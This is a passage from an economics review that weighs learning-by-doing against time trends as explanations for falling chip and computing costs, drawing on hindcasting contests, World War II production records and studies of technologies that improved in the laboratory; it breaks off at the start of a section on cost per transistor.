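In an earlier summary of the paper on learning models, Nordhaus (2011) tried the remedy on US business productivity from 1948 to 2007. A regression on experience alone gave an exponent of 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with every doubling of experience. He then estimated exponents for 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. The estimates made without a trend also had almost no correlation with those made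 with one. Industry data are a crude test of learning because each industry mixes many products and processes, but if the method worked, adding a time trend should not have changed the estimates so much.

Larger swings in production would reduce collinearity, but if falling prices caused the swings, reverse causality would remain. For example, researchers can learn little about how booms affect cost from a boom that began because a new chip was unusually cheap. They need sales to change sharply for a reason unrelated to cost, as weapons orders did during World War II.

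### Moore's law as learning by doing

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, made the most direct attempt to explain progress in computing with Wright's law. They treat Moore's law as a by-product of experience, with the industry becoming more efficient as it makes and sells more computers. Firms gain this experience through practice on the factory floor and by selling to demanding customers, which teaches them which research is worth doing. That research also raises efficiency.

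The data cover computer systems from 1960 to 1999. Price fell at a continuous rate of 0.24 a year, experience grew at 0.39, and the fitted exponent was 0.62, a learning rate of 35%. The fitted line accounts for 92% of the variation in the logarithm of price. But dividing 0.24 by 0.39 also gives 0.62, so the exponent adds almost no information beyond the two trends.

Other results in the paper make learning look like a weaker explanation for falling computer prices. When Jovanovic and Rousseau added a time trend, the trend was statistically significant and the effect of experience no longer was. They set this result aside because their theory has no time trend. They also compared actual prices with the prices that experience would predict, after removing the trend from both. The correlation was 0.94 for motor vehicles and 0.74 for electricity but only 0.08 for computers, which is indistinguishable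 from zero with about 40 years of data. They also note that falls in computer prices came before growth in output, as expected if cheaper computers sell more.

Their measure of output is also a problem, because they calculated the quality-adjusted quantity of computers sold by dividing sales revenue by the same price index they wanted to explain. If the index overstates the rate of price decline by 0.05, it also overstates output growth by 0.05. True rates of 0.19 and 0.34 would then appear as 0.24 and 0.39, and the exponent would rise from 0.56 to 0.62. Economists disagree enough about how to adjust chip prices for quality that an error of this size is quite possible.

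As a theory, though, the model has an interesting implication. It contains the same feedback as Nordhaus's, since firms buy more computers as they get cheaper, and the purchases add experience. In the long run, price falls at this rate:

rate of price decline = b(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α − b) × growth of the labor force

Here α is the share of the economy's output that goes to computers as a form of capital, and Jovanovic and Rousseau usually count improvements in workers' skills as growth of the labor force. Their baseline values (b = 0.62, α = 0.21 and labor growth of 2.05% a year) give about 6% a year, and their alternative values (α = 0.35 and labor growth of 1.05%) give about 14%. Both are well below the 24% they observed, because experience in the model grows fastest while the stock of computers is still small. If learning were the only cause of progress, the fall in computing costs should eventually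 slow even without any physical limit, though the gap between 6% and 14% shows that the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

### Trial and error, and combining ideas

Jovanovic and Rousseau assume that cost follows a power law (one quantity varying as a fixed power of another). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, tried to explain where the power law comes from. In the simplest version of their model, a product has one component whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Engineers try out new designs at random and keep a design only if it is cheaper. If the current cost is c, a random design has a probability c of being cheaper, and a successful one lowers cost by half on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore:

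change in c ≈ −c × (c ÷ 2) = −c² ÷ 2

When the cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and by 0.01 the rate has fallen to one in a hundred. Each halving of the cost takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost becomes inversely proportional to the number of attempts. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, or a learning rate of 50%.

Most products have many components that affect one another. A faster processor, for instance, may need a new cooling system. Suppose that changing one component means changing d components together, including the original, and that engineers keep the change only if the group's total cost falls. Success becomes rarer as d rises, because several random changes must together lower the total cost. The exponent becomes 1 ÷ (γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γd = 3, the learning rate is about 21%, close to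 the 20% that many studies report. When some components have more connections than others, the one that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the total cost, and progress comes in occasional large jumps.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers do not search at random. The theory is also difficult to test because γ is hard to measure independently. But the model is useful for seeing what Wright's law requires. Cost in the model depends on the number of attempts, so Wright's law requires attempts to rise with cumulative production, and nothing in the model ensures that they do. McNerney and colleagues suggest that cumulative production, investment, research spending or even time could be used to measure attempts. If engineers make the same number of attempts every year, cost falls more and more slowly. If attempts grow exponentially, cost falls exponentially, as in the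 time-trend model. On this theory, the long exponential fall in the cost of computing required exponentially growing effort, whether or not chip sales paid for it.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer a mechanism for the time-trend model. Inventors create new ideas by combining old ones, so the number of ideas grows in proportion to its current size, which makes the growth exponential. The possible combinations would eventually run out if science did not keep supplying new basic ideas. Performance improves by 3% to 65% a year depending on the technology, and Basnet and Magee attribute the differences to how strongly components interact and how performance changes with scale. Sales play no direct part in this process, but a fall in sales could still slow the trend if chip revenue pays the inventors' salaries.

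Prices can also follow a learning curve without any change in production cost. *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry* models all chips as providing the same thing, with newer chips providing more of it. If a new chip does twice the work at the same price, no one will pay more than half that price for the old one. The old chip's price falls over its lifetime while the number produced keeps rising, so a chart of price against the number produced looks like learning by doing, even though the cause is competition from the new chip. Intel similarly cut the prices of its older processors in the early 2000s.

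### What experience may stand for

Experience curves are easier to defend if experience means more than practice. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a proxy for the effort put into a technology, and Lafond and colleagues (2020) suggest that it may represent all the accumulated effort specific to a product. If so, the learning exponent also captures the effects of the research, equipment and new factories that come with higher output. For someone asking whether a surge in orders for AI chips will make them cheaper, this combined effect matters much more than the share of it that comes from practice.

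A study of a large chemicals producer by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen supports this view. As Lafond and colleagues recount, the link between cost and experience was strongest for products where the company had run specific research projects to improve manufacturing. Sinclair and co-authors argued that production affects how much a firm can expect to gain from research. The same saving on each unit is worth more to a company that makes more units.

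Part of the disagreement with Nordhaus is therefore about definitions. He counts every source of falling cost other than learning as exogenous, including economies of scale and the returns to research. But some of these would shrink if sales fell, so they are not exogenous in the sense of being independent of sales. Even if Nordhaus is right that researchers overestimate learning, they may not overestimate the total effect of demand by as much.

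Under the broader reading, however, many other quantities could represent effort just as well. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which covers 28 technologies, finds that Sahal's identity also holds when patents or revenue replace cumulative production, but that the exponent depends on the measure. We would expect this if almost any exponentially growing quantity produced a good fit. Reverse causality also remains a problem when experience is called "effort", because cheaper chips bring in more revenue to spend on research.

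A proxy also fails when its relationship with the real cause changes. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, criticizes standard experience curves for using deployment to represent several mechanisms, which may affect each component differently. The same objection applies to chips. Wright's law predicts the same fall in cost for a chipmaker that doubles its cumulative production by running its existing factories for longer as for one that also doubles its research budget.

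## Forecasting contests: does production or the calendar predict cost better?

A law that fits past costs well may still predict future costs badly, so researchers have tested Wright's law and the time-trend model on data they had not used to fit either one. The two predicted costs almost equally well, largely because production grew so steadily.

### How hindcasting works

In a hindcast, a researcher pretends to be at some date in the past, fits a model to the data available by then and forecasts later costs, which the researcher already knows. For example, someone with a chip's yearly costs from 1970 to 1990 could fit both laws to the first ten years, forecast the cost in 1985 and compare it with the real one. They would then repeat this for every other pair of starting year and target year. The usual score is a logarithmic error:

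error = log(actual cost) − log(forecast cost)

With base-10 logarithms, a forecast of $10 has an error of 0.3 if the actual cost is $20 and −0.3 if it is $5. Being wrong by a factor of two therefore counts the same whether the forecast is too low or too high, and whether the product is cheap or expensive.

Hindcasting is a harder test than fitting a curve. A model with more variables can always match old data more closely, but some of what it matches is chance variation that won't recur in the forecast years.

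### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the best-known contest. Their 62 technologies include chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, each with 10 to 39 consecutive years of data on production and on inflation-adjusted cost or price. They tested six laws:

| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Experience | Narrowly the best |
| Wright with a lag | Experience up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
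| Time trend | Date | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current production and experience | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Date and experience | Dropped for overfitting |

The Nordhaus model fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The data could not support it, which is a loss because it was the only one of the six models that allowed for both learning and exogenous progress, and so might have shown how much each contributed.

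That left 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each of the other five laws. They are far from independent, since one surprising year spoils many forecasts for the same product, and the statistical model allows for this. It describes how errors grow with the number of years ahead:

√|error| = α + β × years ahead

For all five laws, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028, which means a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year and by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 after ten. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The time trend's errors grew slightly faster than those of Wright's law, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

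Goddard's law predicts cost from current yearly production alone, so it represents pure economies of scale. Its poor short-term forecasts led Nagy and colleagues to suggest that manufacturers learn from experience as well as benefiting from scale. But the time trend, which uses no production data, also beat Goddard's law at short horizons. Yearly production fluctuates more than cumulative production or time, which alone could make it a worse predictor of next year's cost.

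### Error ranges for transistors, memory and disks

Nagy and colleagues drew each forecast from a line fitted through all the earlier data. If the latest cost happened to lie well above that line, the forecast for the next year dropped abruptly to meet it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead and applied the average yearly change from there. This made short-term forecasts more accurate. It also assumes that a surprise lasts, so that a chip that becomes unexpectedly cheap this year will still be cheaper than expected in ten years. In its simplest form, the expected error for the time trend is then:

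expected squared error = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from unpredictable future changes in cost, which add up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which affects the forecast more with each year ahead.

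Lafond and colleagues derived the matching formula for Wright's law in their 2017 paper on experience curves:

expected squared error = S² × (h + (h² ÷ m) × F² ÷ (P² + V))

S is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in cost that experience does not explain. F is the average growth rate of experience during the forecast, P is its average in the past, and V is the variance of its past growth. If experience always grows at the same rate, F equals P, V is zero, and S equals K. The last fraction then equals one, and the two formulas have the same form. Sahal's identity already implies that the two laws make the same forecasts in this case, and the formulas show that their errors should also be the same size.

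Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 products, using only the five most recent yearly changes for each forecast. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too. They note that Alberth, in an earlier contest, measured horizons in doublings of experience instead of years and found Wright's law much better.

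Their data include four kinds of electronic hardware. The ten-year figures below come from putting their estimates into the two formulas, assuming experience keeps growing at its past average rate. An error factor of 2.4 means that about two-thirds of the time, the actual cost should fall between the forecast divided by 2.4 and the forecast multiplied by 2.4.

| Product | Years of data | Unexplained yearly variation, time trend (K) | Unexplained yearly variation, Wright's law (S) | Ten-year error factor, time trend | Ten-year error factor, Wright's law |
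|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.383 | 0.380 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Hard disks | 19 | 0.314 | 0.364 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 0.202 | 0.227 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

These ranges are wide, but the trends are steep. At its past rate, the cost of a transistor would fall about 150-fold in ten years, with a range of roughly 60-fold to 350-fold. The true ranges are somewhat wider, because a surprise in one year tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond also found that the products that improve fastest are the hardest to predict, which suggests that the cost of computing is harder to forecast than the cost of products that improve more slowly.

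Laser diodes are the most informative case in the table because their production was so uneven. The yearly growth of experience had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 0.12 for transistors. If Wright's law were right, the time trend should have done badly here, because it ignores those swings. Its unexplained variation should have been about 0.28, based on the estimates in the table, but it was 0.20, lower than that of Wright's law. This could be luck, since the data cover only 12 years.

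The wider sample doesn't show whether production or time predicts cost better either. For nine of the 51 products, the growth of experience had a standard deviation above 0.1. Wright's law explained the yearly changes in cost better for five of these, including solar panels, titanium and, by a negligible margin, magnesium. The time trend did better for the other four, including wind turbines.

### Patents as a third predictor

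*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, by Magee, Basnet, Funk and Benson, compared how well time and the number of patents predict performance in 28 technological domains, using patents rather than production as the measure of effort. It reported r², the share of the variation in performance (on a logarithmic scale) that each predictor accounts for. Time had an r² above 0.7 in all 28 domains, while the number of patents had an r² below 0.5 in nine. Performance kept improving exponentially even in domains where patents did not grow exponentially.

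This is some evidence against the view that progress simply follows effort. The 2020 paper *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* goes further, taking the result to suggest that Moore's law is "fundamental over the long-term" and independent of effort. That conclusion depends on patents being a good measure of effort, which is doubtful because firms' legal strategies also affect how much they patent. A high r² for time is also easy to get with anything that improves steadily, and these were fits to past data, not forecasts. The main limitation is that Magee and co-authors had production and revenue data for only one domain, integrated circuits, so their study can't show whether production would have done better than patents or time in the other 27.

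The 2014 version of *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* suggests that the time trend describes long-run progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory. For chips, this would mean that learning lowers the cost of a particular model during its production run, but the long-run trend comes mostly from new models. This division is plausible, although the arrival of new models may also depend on sales.

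### Forecasts that knew future production

In these contests, Wright's law had an advantage that no real forecaster has. To forecast a product's cost in 1985 from data up to 1980, the researchers used its actual production between 1980 and 1985. Someone forecasting from today has to guess future production, and a wrong guess can cause a large error in the cost forecast. If a forecaster overestimated the growth rate of transistor experience by 0.1 a year for ten years, the cost forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.3. That is as large as the error factor for transistors in the table above.

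Actual production can also carry information about actual cost, because cheaper chips sell more. A jump in sales may mean that the price fell. Wright's law uses this information and the time trend doesn't, so Wright's law should have won by a wide margin even if experience had only a modest effect on cost. Its narrow win is therefore weak evidence in its favor.

Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, ran a more realistic test on rockets. They fitted Wright's law to launches up to 2015, then forecast the cost of sending a kilogram to orbit through 2025 using several guesses about how much cargo rockets would carry. The best guess was that cargo would keep growing at its 30-year average rate, but its forecasts stayed within their margins of error only until 2023. Cargo grew by about 4% a year between 2000 and 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020, a change that was hard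 to predict from past data.

Such uneven growth should make it easier to tell the laws apart. From 1960 to 2025, Wright's law accounts for 79% of the variation in the logarithm of launch cost and the time trend for 74%. But much of the recent growth in cargo came after SpaceX introduced a cheaper rocket, the Falcon 9, so some of the correlation probably exists because lower cost raised production. Terzi and Nicoli also found that cost fell by 21% with each doubling of total cargo but by only about 6% with each doubling within one family of rockets. Over the past three decades, the average cost fell more because customers switched to cheaper rockets than because of learning within each family.

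Forecasters using either law also have to assume that its past rate will continue, but neither rate is really constant. *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, compared technologies in different regions as they moved from one phase of growth to the next. The learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases between the earliest phase and the phase of accelerating growth. The yearly rate of cost reduction rose in only 6 of 19 cases between accelerating and steady growth. A rising learning rate need not mean that manufacturers are learning faster, since progress that doesn't depend on production inflates the apparent rate more when production growth slows.

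Despite these problems, simple formulas are still useful for prediction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares earlier forecasts for energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Formulas based on time or production were more accurate than experts, though both underestimated progress for almost every technology.

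### Products whose output fell or jumped

A government can't infer from a near tie in forecasting whether buying more chips would make them cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and experience is well established but the causal link is not. They checked whether the forecast errors were compatible with Wright's law, but did not test whether a spurious correlation could have produced the same errors.

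To tell which law predicts cost better, researchers need products whose production departed from its usual growth, and Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not contain enough of them. Data selection makes the shortage worse. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 of their 66 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Lafond and colleagues started from the remaining 53 and kept only products with growing production. A product with shrinking sales would be one of the best tests, because Wright's law predicts that its cost would almost stop falling.

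For transistors, experience grew at a continuous rate of 0.58 a year while cost fell at 0.50, or 39% a year. If a disruption halved the growth rate of experience, Wright's law would predict that cost falls at 0.25, or 22% a year, while the time trend would still predict 39%. Given the usual year-to-year variation in transistor costs, researchers would need about four years of data to tell which prediction was right with reasonable confidence. But experience is a running total of production, so halving its growth rate would take a severe shock. Yearly production would have to drop by about a quarter and then grow by 34% a year instead of 79%.

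The shock to production needs a cause unrelated to technical progress, such as a trade ban or a wartime order. If production slumped because engineers had run out of ways to make transistors cheaper, Wright's law would look right even if it were wrong.

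## Natural experiments: wartime orders, and technologies that improved before anyone sold them

During World War II, American production of ships, planes and trucks depended much more on the fighting than on unit cost, and it rose steeply and then fell. Economists can therefore use wartime records to estimate how much experience lowered cost, separately from the passage of time. Other evidence comes from technologies that improved in laboratories before any company sold them, when there was no production to learn from.

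### Why wartime orders are a good test

US defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. In a 2020 working paper on whether stimulating demand can drive costs down, Lafond and colleagues analyzed this surge and argued that price had little influence on the size of the orders. In 1940 officials had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had only three: fast delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. This is close to the case in Nordhaus's model where demand elasticity is zero, so falling costs can't raise sales and there is no reverse causality.

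The rise and fall in output also reduces the collinearity between possible causes. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. Labor hours per car kept falling almost throughout. This is evidence against economies of scale as the only cause, because hours would then have risen when output dropped. But a steady time trend would also have kept hours falling, so we can't tell from one product whether experience or time was responsible.

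Lafond and colleagues therefore combined many products in one regression:

change in ln(cost) = −a − b × change in ln(experience) + error

Here a is the monthly rate of exogenous progress, the part of the decline that doesn't depend on how fast experience grew, and b is the learning exponent. They assume a is the same for every product. Suppose experience grows by 20% in a month at one factory and by 2% at another. If experience matters, cost should fall faster at the first. With their estimates for labor hours (a = 0.022 and b = 0.217), labor hours would fall by about 6.0% at the first factory and 2.6% at the second. They also tried adding current monthly output to the regression, but it had almost no effect.

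### Three sets of wartime records

The first set of records has monthly labor hours per unit in 152 series: 124 for aircraft, five for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles. The second has one early and one late unit cost for each of 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The last has price indexes for contracts that branches of the War Department signed between January 1942 and August 1945.

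| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth of experience | Learning exponent (b) | Learning rate | Share of the fall assigned to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

The share in the last column is the time trend divided by the average fall in cost. For labor hours, it is 2.2% ÷ 6.6%, or one-third. These percentages come from the 2020 working paper. In the 2022 published article, Lafond and colleagues likewise conclude that experience and exogenous progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

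Labor hours fell much faster than unit costs, partly because most of the series are for aircraft, which improved unusually quickly. Another likely reason is that factories installed more machinery, which saves labor but costs money. Unit costs are therefore a better guide to what a product costs to make. Their learning rate is 4%, far below the 20% that many studies report.

### How reliable the percentages are

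The split between experience and time depends heavily on the method. When Lafond and colleagues ran the regression on the level of labor hours instead of the monthly change, the time trend dropped from 2.2% to 0.4% a month, which is only about 6% of the total decline. They reasonably prefer monthly changes, because errors in the level tend to persist from one month to the next.

The unit-cost estimate is similarly sensitive. When Lafond and colleagues compared products by their average monthly rates of change, the time trend accounted for about a quarter of the decline, roughly half its previous share, and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect of experience rose but became less certain.

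The contract-price result is the most fragile. Time and experience had a correlation of 0.86 in these data, and the main regression used only seven series. When the regression included both, neither had a statistically significant effect, although experience became significant once current output was added. When Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, but the margin of error was wide enough to include their original estimate. In a separate regression, adding a time trend reversed the sign of the effect for medical and chemical supplies.

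The price indexes also leave out many goods. They exclude products from government-owned factories and, except for the Air Forces, contracts that paid a supplier's costs plus a fixed fee (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021, *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*). The military often used such contracts for new products, which may have had the most room to improve.

Estimates of experience before the war add more uncertainty. American factories made about 300,000 planes during the war and 60,000 before it, so Lafond and colleagues assumed that prewar experience with each model equaled 20% of its wartime production. For the P-61 fighter, with 680 built during the war, this meant adding 136 hypothetical earlier planes. They tried other assumptions and found that only implausible ones raised the time trend's share above about 70%. They made no such correction to the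 labor-hours data, which is partly why experience appears to grow so fast there.

The effect of experience also varied widely between products. Some of the variation in the labor-hours data is due to chance, because many of the series are short. In the contract data, prices rose during the war for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods. Factories had already made large quantities of these goods, so wartime orders added relatively little to their experience. Lafond and colleagues left this branch out of their main regression.

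They advise governments to check whether a product's cost has fallen as production experience grew before trying to lower it by buying the product. For chips, this check is of little use on its own, because their cost would have fallen as experience grew even if that experience had caused none of the progress.

### What the wartime time trend may include

Lafond and colleagues intended the time trend to capture progress across the whole economy. But *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that US manufacturing's total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. General progress in manufacturing is therefore unlikely to have lowered the unit cost of munitions by the 5% a year that the time trend implies.

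The war was also short. Mishina, who studied Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, considered that an advantage, because general technological progress had little time to affect the results. The time trend more likely came from things that munitions factories had in common, such as new machinery, government research or better suppliers. Much of this also resulted from wartime demand, so the time trend doesn't measure what would have happened without the war.

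Lafond and colleagues looked for such shared effects by adding total war spending to the regression. The results were inconsistent and rarely significant. But total spending in a given month is the same for every product, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time.

The wartime shares don't apply directly to chips, because they also depend on how fast experience grew. Experience with transistors has grown by about 5% a month, compared with 20% in the wartime labor data. If experience with the wartime products had grown at the transistor rate, with the same a and b, the time trend would account for about two-thirds of the decline instead of one-third.

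### How much did the Liberty shipbuilders learn?

Liberty ships were once a standard example of learning by doing. According to an earlier draft by Thompson, 16 American shipyards delivered 2,699 of these cargo ships in four years. They were all of one class, so differences between products should not have distorted the results.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) added new data on the yards' physical capital, which considerably changed the estimated rate of learning. Some of the labor savings also came from building lower-quality ships. A 1997 version of the paper measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. At Calship, one of the largest yards, virtually all the increase in output per worker came from more capital, lower quality, changes in technology and fuller use of capacity.

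If a yard bought better equipment because it had a large order, demand did make its workers more productive, though through the equipment rather than through practice. But if a ship took less labor because the yard welded it badly, the yard had just built a worse ship. Most of the wartime estimates don't adjust for quality, so some may overstate the real improvement.

Earlier researchers had estimated that the yards quickly forgot what they had learned, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that they forgot much more slowly, and possibly not at all. If chipmakers are similar, a slump in orders would slow further learning without undoing past gains.

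### How aircraft plants responded to a shortage of capacity

Even in wartime, the government bought more from factories that it expected to deliver, so orders were not random. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows that the aircraft production lines with the most cumulative output by May 1945 had already been the most productive 16 months earlier. Part of the apparent effect of experience may therefore come from efficient plants winning more orders. This problem most affects the labor-hours results of Lafond and colleagues, because most of those data compare aircraft plants.

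Ilzetzki dealt with this problem by using changes in military strategy. Fighters were in demand early in the war to help Britain, bombers in 1943, and transport planes as the Allies advanced across the Pacific and into Italy. For each production line, Ilzetzki predicted demand from the number of planes of the same broad type that all other lines made that month. A surge in bomber production elsewhere, for instance, would predict more orders for a Boeing bomber line, however efficient that line was. This method works if officials chose between bombers and fighters for military reasons, regardless of which plants were improving fastest. Wartime procurement reports support that assumption.

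The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. A production line whose orders rose by 1% more than those of other lines became about a third of a percent more productive within a year. Output per hour of labor and total factor productivity rose by similar amounts, so extra floor space or longer use of existing space doesn't explain the gain. Because these estimates compare production lines with each other, they don't measure how much the war raised the productivity of the whole industry.

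They also can't show that experience was the cause. Current and cumulative output moved so closely together that Ilzetzki could not reliably separate their effects. When the regression included current output, the effect of experience was short-lived. The result is good evidence that demand raised productivity, but it could have done so through scale, practice or a decision to reorganize the factory.

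Demand raised productivity most in plants that were already short of capacity. Ilzetzki measured capacity use as a plant's actual working hours as a share of the hours it would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock. In the median plant, this share peaked at 52% in late 1942, compared with about 35% in normal peacetime. In plants that started above the median, the gain in labor productivity was 60% larger than in the others, and the gain in total factor productivity was about twice as large. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Managers have more reason to find a better way of working when they can't fill a new order by running the factory for longer.

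They did so by several means:

- **Production lines.** Before the war, workers built planes much as a tailor makes a suit. During the war, many plants switched to interchangeable parts and a steady flow of work along a line. Ilzetzki counted these changes in newspapers and company reports, and found that plants with more cumulative output adopted more of the new methods only if they were short of capacity.
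- **Outsourcing.** Smaller "feeder" plants, often in places with more available workers, began to make parts of each plane. Their share of the labor rose from 10% to 30% in the median case.
- **Attendance.** In late 1943, absence cost the median plant about 7% of its working hours. Companies offered bonuses, childcare and buses to work. After a rise in demand, absence increased less in plants with long working weeks than in others.

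The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that demand raised productivity. The count of new methods shows only a correlation, and some executives thought outsourcing was more trouble than it was worth. Ilzetzki also estimates that a 1% rise in demand led plants with little spare capacity to outsource an extra 10 percentage points of their labor, which is too large to take literally.

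Plants that were short of capacity were older on average, and may have differed in other ways too. Controlling for age did not remove the difference in productivity gains, but the instrument then had an F-statistic of only 3, according to the appendix to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024). The F-statistic measures how well the instrument predicts demand, and economists usually want at least 10.

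At Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle, the knowledge that raised productivity was more in the organization of the factory than in the skill of its workers. Ilzetzki, citing Mishina's study, reports that output per worker rose by 240% between the attack on Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, although many skilled workers had left and their replacements stayed only a year or two. Boeing divided the assembly area into smaller sections and delivered parts just before workers needed them, so more people could work on a plane at once without getting in each other's way.

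Productivity at this plant stopped growing when production slowed, so Mishina rejected cumulative output as the cause of the growth. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern in their wider data.

### Improvement without any sales

*Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before any commercial production, which suggests that production is not the only source of progress. Funk and Magee attribute the gains to deliberate research, in which scientists created new materials, changed the processes for making them and reduced the size of features.

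Several technologies that have advanced through laboratory research could be useful for computing. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* lists organic transistors, which use carbon-based materials, as well as carbon nanotubes and superconductors. Nanotubes could be used to make very small transistors, and superconducting circuits could calculate while losing little energy to electrical resistance. The article classifies integrated circuits separately, as an existing technology whose rapid improvement makes new products possible. So the evidence from laboratory technologies is only indirectly relevant to the silicon chips that AI developers buy.

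The mechanisms apply to chips better than the examples do, because chipmakers have also reduced the size of features, introduced new materials and changed their processes. Funk and Magee note that these mechanisms can continue after a product goes on sale, but that researchers have yet to measure how much they contribute compared with learning from production.

The 13 cases show that a product can improve without being sold. They can't show how often this happens, because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, which excludes promising materials that never did. Improving a device in the laboratory is also not enough to make it a cheap product. A researcher may need only a few good transistors to set a record, but a factory has to make billions of them on each chip with very few defects. Production experience could still be essential for that.

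There can be demand for a technology before anyone sells it. A company may pay for years of research because it expects a large market, and a government may do so because it wants the result for its own use. Laboratories can also buy instruments and materials from suppliers that mainly serve existing industries. In the trial-and-error model of McNerney and colleagues, progress depends on the number of attempts, and engineers can make attempts before they have sold anything, as long as someone pays for them.

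To show that the progress was independent of demand, researchers would need to know who funded the work and whether those funders would have paid for it without any prospect of sales. An expected market for AI chips could speed up research on a new kind of transistor long before anyone had experience making it. Wright's law would not capture this effect because it includes only units already produced.

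### How far the evidence carries over to chips

The largest difference between wartime factories and chipmakers is that the factories mostly made fixed designs. Boeing froze the main design of the B-17 after building 134 of the 6,981 it eventually made, and separate centers carried out many of the later modifications. The wartime estimates therefore show how making more of the same product lowers its cost, but most of the gains in AI chips have come from new products. By the wartime measure of cost per unit, Nvidia's AI chips have become more expensive since 2016. Their price-performance rose only because performance increased much faster than price.

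The wartime results are a better guide to what happens during the life of one chip model. More orders could help a manufacturer reduce defects, organize its suppliers and get more from its equipment. Experience with one model may also help with the next, but wartime data on fixed designs are little help in estimating how much.

Missing data on research are a bigger problem for chips than for trucks. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for each product. If research lowered costs and grew along with time and experience, their regression would exaggerate the effects of both. They think the bias is limited because military research often aimed to make weapons better rather than cheaper. In computing, improving the product is the main way to make each calculation cheaper, so an analysis that left out research would miss much of what lowers costs.

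The aircraft industry was also at an unusual stage. Ilzetzki acknowledges that it may have been about to adopt mass production anyway, and that wartime orders only sped up the change. A factory can make that transition only once, and chipmakers made it long ago. In this respect, the US government's purchases of early chips are a closer parallel to the wartime aircraft orders than today's orders for AI chips are. But Ilzetzki points out that studies of wartime ships and trucks found similar learning rates, even though those industries were more mature.

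Contracts differed too. The government reimbursed most aircraft makers for their costs and limited their profits, so they gained little by saving money. A chipmaker that sells at a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, which gives it a stronger reason to cut production costs. But those savings may not lower the price that AI developers pay.

If the growth of experience in making transistors halved from 0.58 to 0.29 a year, Wright's law with its usual fitted exponent would cut the yearly fall in cost from 39% to roughly 22%. With the exponent from the wartime labor data, the yearly fall would slow only to about 35% (the continuous rate would drop from 0.50 to 0.50 − 0.217 × 0.29 = 0.44). With the wartime exponent for unit costs, it would slow to about 38% (a continuous rate of 0.48).

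These figures assume that the rest of the decline continues as before, which would be reasonable if a drop in orders affected only what chipmakers learn from production. If it also led them to cancel new designs or postpone factories, progress could slow by much more, and the wartime exponents would not reflect this.

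## Engineering breakdowns: which technical changes produced the gains

AI chips have become cheaper per calculation mainly because companies designed better ones, not because factories got more practice making old ones. Engineers can often work out how much each technical change contributed, because cost and performance are each a product of quantities they measure separately, such as the number of transistors per square millimeter of silicon or the energy used per multiplication.

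### Cost per transistor

A chip factory processes silicon in wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips. In terms of wafers, Flamm's identity for cost per component becomes:

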